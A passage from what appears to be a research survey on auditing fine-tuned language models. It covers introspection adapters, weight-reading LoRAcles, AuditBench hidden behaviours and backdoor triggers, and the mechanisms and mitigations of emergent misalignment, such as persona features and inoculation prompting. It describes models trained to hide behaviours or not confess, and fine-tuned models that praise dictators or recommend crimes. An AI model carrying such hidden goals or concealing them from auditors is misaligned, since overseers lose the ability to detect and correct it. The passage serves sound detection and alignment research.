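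An auditor can't usually choose how someone else fine-tuned a model. A sensible precaution is to run the same adapter on the base model and on some unrelated fine-tuned models, and to discount anything it also reports about those. This applies the control from Blandfort and Pawar's study to adapters. The remaining reports are hypotheses to test on the model's behaviour. Shenoy and colleagues also trained an adapter on yes-or-no questions about specific behaviours, and it answered more than 90 per cent of them correctly. Such an adapter could help check individual claims, but it wouldn't produce the right hypothesis to check.

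### Whether the adapter reads the update

The name Diff Interpretation Tuning suggests that the adapter interprets the update, but Goel and colleagues leave open whether it works mainly on weights or on activations. In a layer that contains both, the output for an activation x is

y = Wx + ΔWx + Rx

R multiplies the activation, not the update, so ΔW can affect R's output only through the activations that ΔW has changed. In principle, R could still probe the update by adding vectors in early layers that make ΔW produce an informative response in later ones. Or it might do something much simpler and make the model describe what its activations already represent.

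The best evidence for the simpler account comes from very small adapters that Shenoy and colleagues trained on Qwen3-14B. The smallest was a single bias vector added to the activations at layer 20, which made correct reports 2.38 times as common as with no adapter. The vector is the same for every fine-tuned model and every token, so it can't contain instructions for decoding particular behaviours, and the differences between reports must have come from the fine-tuned models. A rank-1 adapter on a single layer achieved 68.9 per cent of the performance of a rank-16 adapter on all layers.

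These small adapters worked best around the middle of the network and much less well near the end. Shenoy and colleagues infer that they switch the model into a mode of describing itself, which has to happen early enough for the remaining layers to act on it. The full adapter could still be doing a more elaborate kind of reading, because the small adapters don't account for everything it achieves. Correct reports were rare to begin with, so 2.38 times as many is still not a large share.

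Shenoy and colleagues also applied the logit lens to one model, which had learned to attach a warning about hazards and protective gear to every sentence. Without an adapter, when they asked the model about its behaviour, words related to these warnings were prominent in some intermediate layers but faded before the last one. With a small adapter, the words persisted to the last layer and appeared in the answer. This fits the idea that the model already had the information and the adapter only helped it reach the output. But this is a single case, and assistants often talk about safety when describing themselves. Measuring the same words in a model without this habit would show how much of the signal came from the fine-tuning.

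Another experiment tested whether an adapter could reveal a behaviour already present in its base model, where there is no update to read. The team used an AuditBench model as the base model and trained an adapter on further fine-tuned versions of it, with labels that covered only the newly added behaviours. They then attached the adapter to the AuditBench model itself and asked it about its behaviour. It described its original hidden behaviour in 8 and 10 per cent of answers for the two behaviours they tried, compared with none before. When the same behaviours were introduced as updates after the adapter's training, the rates were 22 and 26 per cent. An adapter that could detect only differences from its base model should have found nothing in the first case. The lower rates suggest that training partly taught the adapter to ignore what all the models had in common.

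Kutsyk and Zieliński built a rival adapter on the assumption that a fine-tuned model represents its behaviour but doesn't use that representation when someone asks about it. Their method first computes a direction v, the model's average activation on prompts from its fine-tuning data minus its average activation on neutral prompts. It then trains an adapter for that one model to keep v active while the model answers general questions about itself. For an activation h, the main penalty is

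max(0, 0.2 − cos(h, v))

which is zero once h points sufficiently towards v. A second penalty keeps the model describing the behaviour in English, since otherwise it may perform it, for instance by answering in French. A third term, the usual loss on the text of the answers, keeps them from turning into refusals.

This adapter had an average hit rate of 66 per cent on the eight models, compared with 39 per cent for the introspection adapter. Of its answers, 29 per cent were invented, compared with 59 per cent for the introspection adapter. The comparison is unequal because this adapter's method needs the fine-tuning data or something very similar, which auditors often lack.

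Because the method has access to the data, the adapter might also merely be repeating what is in them. To check this, Kutsyk and Zieliński applied the method to five snapshots from the training of the model that switches to French. In the first two, the model did not yet switch reliably, and at most 8 per cent of questions were hits. In the last three, it switched reliably, and more than half of the questions were hits, although the data had not changed. Replacing v with a random direction produced no correct reports. At least for this behaviour, then, the reports depended on what the model had come to represent. Steering with v without training an adapter did not work in their one test, so activating the right direction was not enough to produce a description.

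If adapters mostly bring out what a model already represents, it is unclear why Goel and colleagues' adapter could name hidden topics in models trained to behave normally without the trigger. One possible explanation is that the training kept only the outputs normal, so the activations could still be shifted towards basketball all the time. Wang and colleagues found that a constant steering vector can be enough even for a backdoor. To test this explanation, one could look for such a shift in the topic models and replace it with the base model's values, as Minder and colleagues did for the baking models. If the adapter could then no longer name the topic, it had been relying on the shift; otherwise, it must be using some other trace of the update.

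## Models that take adapter weights as input

Self-description can suffer from interference between the adapter and the update, and from training the model not to confess. Both problems can be avoided by giving the update's weights to a separate language model, which answers questions about them without the fine-tuned model ever being run. GPT-6 Astra attempted this without special training, but the models described here learn from thousands of updates with known answers. Their task is harder than self-description in one respect, because they have to learn what the base model would do with the weights without running it.

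*Weight Oracles* (2026) trains language models to read all the weights of small transformers. According to *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, the language models simulate the transformers with up to 99 per cent accuracy, while ordinary code handles the operations that involve no weights. The most ambitious system for weight updates is *LoRAcles* (De Schamphelaere, Bauer and colleagues, 2026), presented at ICML.

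### One update, many pairs of matrices

An adapter file stores the thin matrices B and A, not their product. This is a problem for any model that reads the file, because many pairs give the same update. For any invertible matrix G with r rows and r columns,

(BG)(G⁻¹A) = BA

Replacing B with BG and A with G⁻¹A, for any invertible matrix G, leaves the update BA unchanged. At rank 1, G is a single number, so doubling every entry of B and halving every entry of A changes the stored weights but not the update. At higher ranks, G can also mix the columns of B. A model trained on the stored entries may therefore learn patterns that depend on the choice of factorisation and not on the update.

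Han, Neri and colleagues (2026), in *W2T*, remove the ambiguity with singular value decomposition, which depends only on the product. To avoid computing the full product, they first write B = Q₁R₁ and Aᵀ = Q₂R₂. The columns of each Q have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, and each R has only r rows and r columns. This gives

ΔW = Q₁ (R₁R₂ᵀ) Q₂ᵀ

and the decomposition of the small middle matrix yields that of the whole update. At rank 16, the middle matrix has 256 entries, compared with 16.8 million for an update to a matrix 4,096 wide. One ambiguity remains, since flipping the signs of both uᵢ and vᵢ changes nothing, so Han and colleagues fix the signs by convention.

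One test of W2T used adapters for an image generator, each trained on photographs of faces with certain attributes. W2T predicted the attributes from the weights with a macro-F1 score of 50.4 out of 100 (macro-F1 penalises both misses and false alarms). Three networks that read B and A directly scored at most 15.6. An earlier network that handles the ambiguity in its own layers scored 48.6, so most of the gain seems to come from resolving the ambiguity, by either method. On Llama adapters trained on text expressing particular emotions, W2T scored only 5.7, though this was still the best result. W2T can also only predict labels that someone has chosen in advance.

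### From singular vectors to input tokens

LoRAcles answer in free text. The model page for a development version, *LoRAcle*, explains how an update to Qwen3-Coder-30B becomes input:

1. Decompose the update to each of seven kinds of matrix in each of 48 layers, and keep the 16 strongest components.
2. Keep one vector from each component. For matrices that take their input from the residual stream, the running vector that all layers read and add to, this is the input pattern σᵢvᵢ. For matrices that write to the stream, it is the output vector σᵢuᵢ.
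3. Write a prompt with a placeholder for each of the resulting 16 × 48 × 7 = 5,376 vectors, followed by a question.
4. After the second layer, add each vector to the activation at its placeholder, using the length-matching formula that Karvonen and colleagues used for activation oracles.

The model that reads these vectors is the base model with its own LoRA adapter. This helps because the vectors come from the base model's activation space, where many directions already represent something. It also means each base model needs its own reader.

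For each component, the format gives the reader either the pattern that the update responds to or the vector that it writes, never both, so the reader has to infer how they connect. The formula rescales every vector, which removes the singular value, so only the order of the components indicates their strength. The published code also doesn't fix the signs, so the reader has to learn that a vector and its opposite can come from the same update. A full fine-tune goes through the same procedure after the developers reduce each matrix of the update to 16 components.

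### Questions written from ordinary documents

For their self-reporting adapters, Goel and colleagues and Shenoy and colleagues needed updates whose topics or behaviours they had chosen and labelled. De Schamphelaere and colleagues get their labels from ordinary text. They train a small adapter on a few documents from a pretraining collection, then train the reader to answer questions about those documents. This requires few enough resources to repeat for 100,000 adapters.

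A public dataset from the project, also called *LoRAcles*, has about 27,600 training examples, with between 1 and 22 documents per adapter. Some questions are only about the topic, while others require a summary, a list or a specific fact. For an adapter trained on advice about asthma, the target answer mentions wet mopping in place of sweeping. For a question about the Angelfish Blue Hole, an underwater cave in the Bahamas, the answer includes its depth of 67 metres. All four yes-or-no questions in the dataset's preview have the answer "yes". If the rest of the dataset is similar, a model trained on it would learn to answer "yes" to any yes-or-no question.

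None of this training text describes a chatbot with a hidden motive, but *LoRAcles* claims that its reader models can still detect one. Doing so requires generalising from "this adapter learned about asthma" to "this adapter makes the model favour Russia", which is a large step.

### Testing whether the reader uses the weights

The reader could write a fluent description using only the question and general knowledge of what people train models on. The Qwen3-Coder version was tested for this on 181 adapters held out of training. The test measured the reader's loss on the correct answers with three kinds of input vectors.

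| Vectors given to the reader | Loss per answer token |
|---|---|
| From the adapter the question is about | 1.80 |
| Random numbers | 2.49 |
| From another adapter | 2.68 |

The right adapter's vectors made each token of the correct answer about 2.4 times as probable, on average, as another adapter's vectors did. A reader that ignored its input vectors would have the same loss in all three rows, and one that only detected whether the vectors came from a real adapter would do equally well with the right adapter and the wrong one. The wrong adapter's vectors gave even worse results than random numbers, as one would expect if the reader's predictions follow the content of the vectors, because another adapter's content would then lead to a confident answer about the wrong subject.

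The random vectors are an imperfect baseline because they differ from anything the reader was trained on, which alone could raise the loss. The average vectors of many adapters would be a better baseline. Comparing the right adapter with the wrong one avoids this problem.

A reader model with a low loss may still write incorrect descriptions on its own, because just knowing the topic makes many of the answer's words more likely. According to *LoRAcle*, this version reliably recovers the subject and style of an adapter's training text but can attach a fact to the wrong person or thing, for example by describing the right event but giving the wrong name.

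ceselder's *Dynamic-rank LoRAcle (v2, rslora)* applies the same control to a development version of a reader for Qwen3-14B that accepts adapters of different ranks. In the first attempt, the losses for the right and wrong adapters stayed equal throughout training, which showed that the reader was not working. It also identified none of AuditBench's hidden behaviours. After a change in how the training adapters were scaled, the gap between the losses grew to 0.49, and the reader began to succeed on AuditBench.

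### What the readers can report

*LoRAcles* claims state-of-the-art results on AuditBench for models that read Qwen3-14B and Llama 3.3 70B adapters. It also reports that these models can detect subtle changes, such as those from subliminal learning, and describe some of the behaviours in full fine-tunes. Performance improved smoothly as the number of training adapters grew to 100,000, though De Schamphelaere and colleagues think the method may need refinement to scale further.

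The most interesting claim about LoRAcles is that they are the first tool with non-trivial performance at stating semantic backdoor triggers, which depend on the input's meaning rather than an exact string. Goel and colleagues' adapters never recovered the three-digit codes used as triggers. A weight reader may have an advantage because at least half of its input consists of patterns that the update responds to, and nobody has to find a prompt that activates the backdoor. But a trigger such as "the user mentions cooking" is easier to express as a direction in activation space than an arbitrary code, so the two results don't show which method is better at finding triggers.

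Development figures suggest that "non-trivial" performance may still be low. The model page *loracle-ablation-N2500-loras* compares readers trained on between 2,500 and 25,000 adapters. As the number of adapters grew, the share of correct answers on AuditBench rose from 4.8 to 9.8 per cent, with a dip along the way, but on a separate set of 20 models with triggers it fell from 15.0 to 6.2 per cent. The fall could be chance with so few models, and the final readers, which were trained on four times as many adapters, may score differently.

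De Schamphelaere and colleagues acknowledge that LoRAcles tend to invent answers and currently reveal only the most salient changes in behaviour. The second limit restricts them mostly to narrow fine-tuning. For a model such as the reward-model sycophant, which has 52 biases that serve one aim, an auditor might get a correct account of the most obvious bias and learn nothing about the rest.

### Writing a document back from an adapter

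Someone who wants to know everything an adapter teaches needs more than the name of its main change. In *From LoRA to Language*, Dintakurthy Swadha, Shekar and colleagues (2026) tried to recover whole documents. These documents were agent skills, which are written instructions for a class of tasks, such as reviewing code. Developers normally put a skill in the model's prompt, but some now convert it into an adapter to save space, and the text is then lost.

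The team scored each recovered document against a fixed list of the original's key instructions:

coverage = (instructions fully stated + ½ × instructions partly stated) / all instructions

They repeated the test with an adapter made from a different skill. The results are for 37 skills and Qwen3-8B.

| Method | Runs the adapter? | Coverage | With the wrong adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieve the closest known document | No | 26.9% | – |
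| Learned encoding of the weights | No | 22.7% | 22.5% |
| Keywords and similar instructions | No | 22.3% | 1.6% |
| Executing Writer | Yes | 38.7% | 1.5% |
| Executing Writer with keywords and instructions | Yes | 43.7% | 1.3% |

The learned encoding compresses the adapter into a short sequence of vectors, which a language model uses as input when writing the document. The language model's score hardly changed when the encoding came from the wrong adapter, so it was not using the encoding. Its score probably came from the keywords and similar instructions it had also received. Dintakurthy Swadha and colleagues calculate that the encoding conveyed about one bit per 1,000-token document, whereas identifying one of their 11,000 training skills would take 13.4 bits. Another network, trained to match adapters to documents, chose the correct match out of 237 for all 37 skills, so the information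 was in the weights.

This seems to contradict LoRAcles. The difference in loss between the right and the wrong adapter was at most 0.006 per token for the encoding, against about 0.87 for the Qwen3-Coder reader, although both teams trained on more than 10,000 adapters. The input format may explain the gap, since LoRAcles put thousands of singular vectors directly into the base model. The adapters also differed. Updates for two different skills had an average cosine similarity of 0.88, so only a small part of each was specific to its skill. A short answer about a topic is also much easier for a reader to get right than a document full of detailed instructions. Training a LoRAcle on the skill adapters would show which of these differences matters.

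The Executing Writer succeeded by no longer taking the skill adapter's weights as input. It is a trained adapter added on top of the skill adapter, as in Goel and colleagues' method, and the combined model writes the document.

How the skill adapter was trained affects how much can be recovered from it even more than the choice of method does. The team trained some adapters to recite a document, and others only to give the answers a model gives when the document is in its prompt. On 41 skills from a public benchmark, the Executing Writer recovered 90 to 93 per cent of the prose instructions from rank-64 reciting adapters, but only 1 to 2 per cent from those trained only on answers. Recovering instructions from a reciting adapter is closer to retrieving a stored text than to explaining a change in behaviour.

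### Trying the recovered text in use

How well a recovered document matches a checklist may not reflect how useful it is, so Dintakurthy Swadha and colleagues wrote 323 tasks that depend on the 41 skills and gave the base model each document in its prompt. The model scored 55.5 per cent without a skill document and 77.0 per cent with the original. Documents recovered from rank-64 reciting adapters raised the score to between 73.8 and 75.1 per cent, which is 85 to 91 per cent of the original's benefit. Documents recovered from the behavioural adapters gave essentially no benefit, but those adapters had learned something, because attaching them directly gave 47 to 58 per cent of the original's benefit.

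The team also gave the documents to an agent based on Claude Haiku 5.5 and ran it on four benchmark tasks with tests that other people had written. The agent passed 59.7 per cent of the tests without a skill, 85.0 per cent with the original and about 83 per cent with the recovered versions. On a task about detecting network intrusions, however, the agent succeeded in five of eight runs with the original and in none with one of the recovered versions.

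For behavioural adapters, an agent based on Claude ran the base and adapted models side by side and wrote a skill from the differences. The main test was ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. The base model won 25 per cent of the games, and the adapter raised this to 81 per cent. The agent's skills, without the adapter, raised it to 58 per cent. Skills from an agent that had studied an adapter for a different task raised it to 52 per cent, a difference well within the noise. The improvement is therefore weak evidence that the skills explain the adapter, because a capable agent can work out how to do household chores without learning anything from it.

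The result was different for an adapter that had learned arbitrary conventions for Docker configuration files. Skills written from this adapter gave exactly the right output in 21 per cent of cases, while skills written from the wrong adapter never did. A skill's usefulness is therefore evidence about an adapter only if nobody could have guessed what the adapter had learned.

### Why the weight lens was not specific

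To get a behaviour that no one could guess, Dintakurthy Swadha and colleagues trained two more ALFWorld adapters to take a pointless extra step. One model types "inventory" just before the winning move, and the other types "look" after first picking something up. The agent that ran the models stated the right rule in 10 of 12 sessions.

The team then looked for the rules in the weights alone by applying the logit lens to the singular vectors of the updates. The word for the hidden rule came first, but it also came first for the ordinary ALFWorld adapter, which had no hidden rule, as did most of the game's other commands. All the adapters had learned to play by typing commands, and the lens detected that shared training. Without the ordinary adapter for comparison, the method would have seemed to find the hidden rule.

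A lens applied to activations did separate the three adapters. For each adapter, the team averaged the difference between the adapted and base models' activations at 200 points in the game, then subtracted the mean of the three averages. At one layer, "inventory" then ranked first for the first adapter, compared with 447th and 5,113th for the other two. The team picked that layer after seeing the results, so the finding is weaker than the ranks make it look.

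Subtracting the mean may account for part of the advantage. When the team earlier extracted keywords from the skill adapters' weights, removing what the adapters shared raised the proportion of keywords found in the right document from 40 to 73 per cent. Subtracting the mean from the ALFWorld weights as well would be a fairer test of whether they reveal the rule.

### Competing claims on AuditBench

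In April 2026, Shenoy and colleagues claimed state-of-the-art results on AuditBench for their introspection adapters, and LoRAcles later made the same claim. The blog post *svd on weight differences for model auditing* also reports high success rates for rank truncation on the document-trained models.

*WaXup* (Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé, 2026) improved introspection adapters by addressing the shortage of training examples in another way. A standard introspection adapter had memorised its 520 training models within about 300 steps. *WaXup* created additional models by averaging the weights of two existing ones, and trained the adapter to describe the behaviours of both. This raised the share of correct answers on AuditBench by 4.7 percentage points, or 31 per cent, which implies a rise from about 15 to 20 per cent. Rescaling the updates without combining them did not improve the best score, so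 the benefit came from combining models and not just from varying the input.

| Method | What it uses | Attempts | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introspection adapter with an investigator agent | Fine-tuned model, run with the adapter | 10 guesses after questioning | Successful runs | 59% |
| Introspection adapter alone | The same | Many answers | Models with at least one correct answer | 50 of 56 |
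| Rank truncation | Base model with part of the update | 10 guesses from 15 answers | Successful audits | 85–98% (document-trained), 18–38% (transcript-trained) |
| WaXup | Fine-tuned model, run with the adapter | 50 answers | Correct answers | About 20% |
| Development LoRAcle | Update only | 6 answers | Models with at least one correct answer | 48.2% |
| The same LoRAcle | Update only | 6 answers | Correct answers | 13.1% |

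The last two rows count the same reader's answers in two ways, and the reader looks far better than WaXup on one count but worse on the other. If every answer had an independent 13.1 per cent chance of being correct, six answers would include at least one correct one 57 per cent of the time, so the higher figure may reflect little more than the number of attempts. The higher figure is also a peak, because ceselder chose the training checkpoint that did best on AuditBench. It was 35.7 per cent in a separate series of tests with the same number of singular components.

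Scores obtained with the investigator agent are even harder to compare because they depend on the agent's skill as well as on the tool. The prompts and target models also differ between studies. The tests of rank truncation used 15 questions that invited confessions, while those of WaXup used 50 general ones. Boëlle and colleagues and ceselder tested Qwen3-14B versions of the benchmark, while Shenoy and colleagues worked mainly with Llama 3.3 70B.

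The wording of the correct answer can affect scores as much as any of the factors above. According to ceselder, replacing AuditBench's official descriptions of the behaviours with loose paraphrases raises scores by a factor of 1.3 to 2.5. This increase is larger than the improvement from WaXup.

A fair comparison would test every method with the same target models, number of answers, official descriptions and judge, then repeat the test using the same investigator agent throughout. It would also count the hidden behaviours that each method reports for models fine-tuned on ordinary, harmless data. None of the figures in the table penalises invented answers, a fault that De Schamphelaere and colleagues warn about in their own readers.

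## Emergent misalignment and its competing explanations

In most of the tests so far, researchers trained a behaviour into a model and checked whether a method could find it. With emergent misalignment, questioning the model reveals the behaviour, but the training data never demonstrated it. Researchers disagree about what inside the model produces the behaviour and why training leads to it.

### The finding and its control

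Betley and colleagues reported the effect in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code containing a security flaw. The fine-tuned model also began praising dictators and recommending crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code. A second language model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, so that gibberish would not count as misaligned. According to Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, 20 per cent of answers were misaligned on eight questions the team had selected, and 6 per cent on 48 questions fixed in advance.

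The control dataset used nearly the same flawed code but presented it as material for a security course. A model fine-tuned on this version showed little of the broad misalignment, so learning to write flawed code can't by itself explain the effect. The two datasets differed in the apparent intent of the assistant supplying the code.

The control does not always give such a clear result. When Nadaf fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on each dataset, 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of answers were misaligned after the insecure version and 4.5 to 8.0 per cent after the educational one. The effect also varies between models. Schreiber and Goldstein found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion weights. Yet Turner and colleagues (2025) made a model with 14 billion weights give misaligned answers 40 per cent of the time by training it on bad advice about medicine, finance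 or extreme sports. They also found that a rank-1 adapter on a single matrix could produce the effect. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, produced emergent misalignment by training on harmless answers that expressed unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos.

### Characters learned in pretraining

At OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the mechanism with a sparse autoencoder. They trained it on GPT-4o's activations on pretraining text and then proceeded in four steps:

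1. Run GPT-4o and its misaligned versions on 44 test prompts, and rank the autoencoder's 2.1 million features by how much their average activation has grown.
2. Steer GPT-4o with each of 1,000 features that grew, and keep the ten that cause the most misalignment while leaving at least 90 per cent of answers coherent.
3. Steer the misaligned models away from these ten features and check that they improve.
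4. Read the texts that activate each feature most.

The most effective feature was active on quotations from morally questionable characters and on role-play jailbreaks of chat models. The team called it the "toxic persona". Adding it to GPT-4o produced answers in the style of a comic villain, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several of the other nine features were active on sarcasm.

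The team based an explanation on this. In pretraining, a model learns to imitate many characters, some of them malicious. Strengthening a malicious character lowers the fine-tuning loss because it makes the bad answers in the data more probable, but it also makes the character's other behaviors more probable.

The team chose the ten features partly for their steering effects, so successful steering is not independent evidence. Three other results are stronger evidence. The growth of the toxic persona feature separated all the misaligned models in the study from all the aligned ones. The feature also grew when only 5 per cent of the training answers were bad, although the model still scored zero on the misalignment test. And when the team ranked features using only the fine-tuning data, without the test prompts, the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still in the top 100.

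The toxic persona feature doesn't account for all of the misbehaviour, however. Steering with it increased recommendations of illegal acts but not factual errors, while steering with one of the sarcasm features increased factual errors. No single feature reproduced the mix of misbehaviour seen in any of the fine-tuned models. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found a similar range of features in four open-weight models. Features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation grew stronger, while features for safety and for the assistant's identity weakened.

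The misalignment was easy to reverse. The GPT-4o model gave misaligned answers only 0.1 per cent of the time after 35 steps of training on secure code, and 0.5 per cent after 35 steps on correct health advice. This fits the idea that fine-tuning changes which character the model plays more than what it knows. But quick recovery can be misleading, as *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found. A few aligned examples also seemed to remove the misalignment almost at once in that study, but the researchers traced much of this effect to differences in answer length. After matching the lengths, they could misalign and realign the models repeatedly.

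### One direction for many datasets

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) used a simpler tool than an autoencoder. They took aligned and misaligned answers from a misaligned Qwen2.5-14B model and subtracted the average activations:

v = mean h(misaligned answers) − mean h(aligned answers)

Steering the original model with v made it misaligned, and removing v from the fine-tuned model made it mostly aligned. Fine-tuning on different kinds of bad advice produced nearly the same direction, with cosine similarities above 0.8 in all but four layers. A direction from one model also removed 90 and 78 per cent of the misalignment in two others trained on different data. Some agreement is expected because all the models started from the same base model, but the transfer shows that the direction affects more than one set of learned phrases. *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating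 Emergent Misalignment* (2026) extends the test to four model families, using random vectors of matched strength as a control, and reports that directions transfer unevenly between families.

The rank-1 adapters allow a comparison between this direction and the weight update. If a rank-1 adapter caused misalignment by writing v directly, its output vector B should point the same way as v. Nadaf reports a cosine similarity of only 0.04 between them, but by layer 40 their downstream effects had a similarity of 0.42. Later layers apparently turn what the adapter writes into a shift along the direction that matters. Comparing only B with v would wrongly suggest that the two are nearly unrelated.

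### Accounts from 2026

Both v and the ranking of persona features come from models that are already misaligned. Nadaf looked for the structure before misalignment, using an unmodified Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Nadaf ran the same answers through the model twice, once after an instruction that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that described the speaker as careful. Because the answers were identical, the difference in activations had to come from how the speaker was described. Nadaf kept the four main directions of this difference for each of four subjects, including code, and found that the four sets overlapped 657 times as much as random ones would. Nadaf uses this overlap to define a persona subspace.

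Nadaf then removed the subspace from the activations throughout a fine-tuning run on bad advice, and the model never became broadly misaligned. Adding the subspace to the original model made it more misaligned than the fine-tuned one. Removing it only after fine-tuning reduced misalignment by 36 per cent. The subspace therefore seems to matter more when the behaviour is forming than when it is later expressed, although a weaker intervention could also explain the smaller effect after fine-tuning. All the measurements come from a single model.

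Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, object to both the shared direction and the persona. They argue that a fine-tuned model simply generalises from its training data to prompts that the base model represents in a similar way. For 822 prompts, they measured how far the base model's activation lay from the average activation on the training prompts:

distance = 1 − cos(h(prompt), average h(training prompts))

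After fine-tuning, the models gave more misaligned answers to closer prompts. The rank correlation between distance and misalignment averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 for the base models' answers. Li and colleagues averaged the scores within groups of up to 20 prompts and used the best layer for each model, so a single prompt is harder to predict than this correlation suggests. Distance also did not predict the effect of adding random tokens to a prompt, which often changed the answers a great deal.

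Their evidence against a single direction is more direct. In Olmo 3.1, medical and financial advice gave similar directions, with a cosine of 0.77, but medical advice and insecure code gave directions with a cosine of −0.04. The earlier agreement may be largely due to the advice datasets' shared format. When Li and colleagues rewrote the same content as code instead of advice, it caused only about half as much misalignment.

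### Rival explanations or different levels

The table gives the main interventions. The test questions and judges differ between studies, so only the figures within a row are comparable.

| Source | Intervention | Misaligned answers before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soligo and colleagues | Remove v at every layer of the fine-tuned model | 17% | 0.25% |
| Soligo and colleagues | Remove v at one layer | 17% | 4% |
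| Vetter and colleagues | Steer aligned models with single persona features | Not given | Up to 62% |
| Nadaf | Remove the persona subspace throughout fine-tuning | 27.7% | 0.0% (random subspace: 27.5%) |
| Nadaf | Add the persona subspace to the untouched model | 0.0% | 45.4% (random vector: no misalignment) |
| Li and colleagues | Remove the medical model's own direction | 4.48% | 1.30% |
| Li and colleagues | Remove the insecure-code model's direction from the medical model | 4.48% | 15.28% |

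Much of this can be read as one process described at different levels. The update changes the output of a few layers, later layers turn this into a shift in the activations, and the shift strengthens features that resemble characters. On this reading, the direction and the persona are the same change, described first by its location in the activations and then by its meaning to the model. Checking this would require an autoencoder and a shared direction for the same model. The best-known autoencoder example is from GPT-4o and the best-known shared direction is from Qwen, so their vectors can't be compared. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) argues that the whole field has this problem, because its explanations rest on models and training setups too different for them to be tested against one another.

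The accounts conflict over whether all the training datasets lead to the same internal change. In the last row of the table, removing the proposed universal direction triples the misalignment, which is hard to reconcile with a single direction shared across datasets. Removing a random direction from the same model would show how much of that increase comes from removing any direction at all. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* also notes that different attention heads may produce similar directions.

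Li and colleagues' case against personas is weaker. They told base models to be evil, or showed them eight evil answers, and found that misalignment no longer fell with distance from the training data. For the evil instruction, the average correlation was almost zero, but it was −0.66 for Olmo, as strong as after fine-tuning, and +0.69 for Gemma. An instruction also sets the character for a whole conversation, whereas fine-tuning could make a character more likely mainly in contexts like those in the training data. Measuring a persona feature in the same fine-tuned model, on prompts near to and far from the training data, would help to decide between the two accounts.

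The correct explanation may also depend on whether the model was trained with an adapter or with full fine-tuning, even when the data is identical. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026), Drake and Eberstadt found that a LoRA update from insecure code was 3.7 times as concentrated along a persona direction as expected by chance. Full fine-tuning on the same code produced an update about as concentrated along that direction as those of harmless controls, and it moved the activations the opposite way.

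### Why the broad change was easier to learn

None of this explains why training produced a broad change rather than a narrow one. A model could fit a dataset of bad medical advice by giving bad medical advice and staying honest on other subjects. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't produce such a model, but researchers can train one by adding a penalty for changing its answers on those other subjects.

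Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) compared the narrow and general solutions on efficiency, meaning how far an update of a given size lowers the training loss, and stability, meaning how little the loss rises when the update is perturbed. According to the summary in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, the general solution was much easier to reach by these measures. Training moves in small steps, so it plausibly finds a small change that lowers the loss a lot before it finds one that has to be larger and more exact.

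Attempts to reach a narrow solution in other ways have had mixed results. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* reports no success with alternative learning schedules, including ones that repeatedly raise the learning rate to push the model out of its current solution. The few runs that seemed better aligned lost most of their advantage with more test answers, which suggests it was noise. Schreiber and Goldstein had more success by training less. On closed models, where they could not stop early at a saved checkpoint, a lower learning rate removed 76.5 per cent of the misalignment and kept 97.7 per cent of the performance on the trained task.

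The broad misbehaviour tends to appear late in training, so a change that is easier to learn need not appear earlier. Efficiency also describes the preference for the broad change more than it explains it, because it leaves open why that change is so efficient for this base model. One possible answer, from the persona account, is that pretraining has already linked bad advice on one subject to bad conduct on others. Minegishi and colleagues (2026) propose an explanation that doesn't rely on personas. They suggest that features close together in activation space share gradients, so strengthening one also strengthens its neighbours. According to Nadaf, they offer this as an intuition and don't measure the gradients.

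### The same answers under another instruction

Inoculation prompting tests how the text before an answer affects what a model learns from that answer, by changing only that text. Tan and colleagues began every training example with a short system prompt, an instruction that precedes the conversation, asking for the unwanted trait. They then tested the model without the prompt.

The simplest example used maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. GPT-4.1 normally learns both habits from this data, but with "You always speak in Spanish" before each training example, it learned to write in capitals and still answered in English. For emergent misalignment, the prompt was "You are a malicious, evil assistant". Training with this prompt greatly reduced the broad misalignment caused by insecure code, cheating on tasks and the unpopular tastes. The models still showed the narrow behaviour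 when tested without the prompt.

The wording of the prompt matters. A prompt stating that the model's code often has a subtle error also worked. A very similar prompt that mentioned writing code but not the errors did not work, and neither did a meaningless string. In another experiment, the team taught a small Qwen model that Bob speaks Spanish. "You are Bob" then worked as an inoculation against Spanish, which it had not done before. The instruction's effect thus depends on what the model already associates with it, though a companion prompt about Alice, who writes in capitals, worked much less well.

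Tan and colleagues suggest that inoculation makes the training answers less surprising. For an answer token y after a user's message x, the loss without and with an instruction s is

−log P(y | x) and −log P(y | s, x)

Suppose the instruction raises the probability of y from 1 to 50 per cent. The loss falls from 4.6 to 0.7, and the gradient on the model's score for that token roughly halves, from 0.99 to 0.5. Training should then change the model's general character less. The security-course control would work the same way, since a request for flawed code makes such code unsurprising even from an assistant with no malice. Nadaf found some support for this in the first step of training. An inoculating instruction reduced that step's push towards misaligned answers, and a scrambled instruction of the same length reduced it about a tenth as much. Nadaf did not continue those runs to see how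 the models turned out.

Alternatively, the model may still learn the trait but tie it to certain contexts. Tan and colleagues found that various system prompts brought the misalignment back in inoculated models, and in models trained on the educational code. Dubiński and colleagues, in *Conditional misalignment* (2026), measured this in models that had learned to identify as Hitler. One inoculation prompt lowered misaligned answers from 11 to 2 per cent, but some test prompts raised them to 13 per cent. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that a prompt revives the suppressed behaviour more strongly the closer its activations are to those of the inoculation context, and that similarity between the texts alone predicts this less well. Both explanations can be true, because once a model has learned to predict bad behaviour after one instruction,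 training puts less pressure on it to change its behaviour everywhere.

### What changing the training can show

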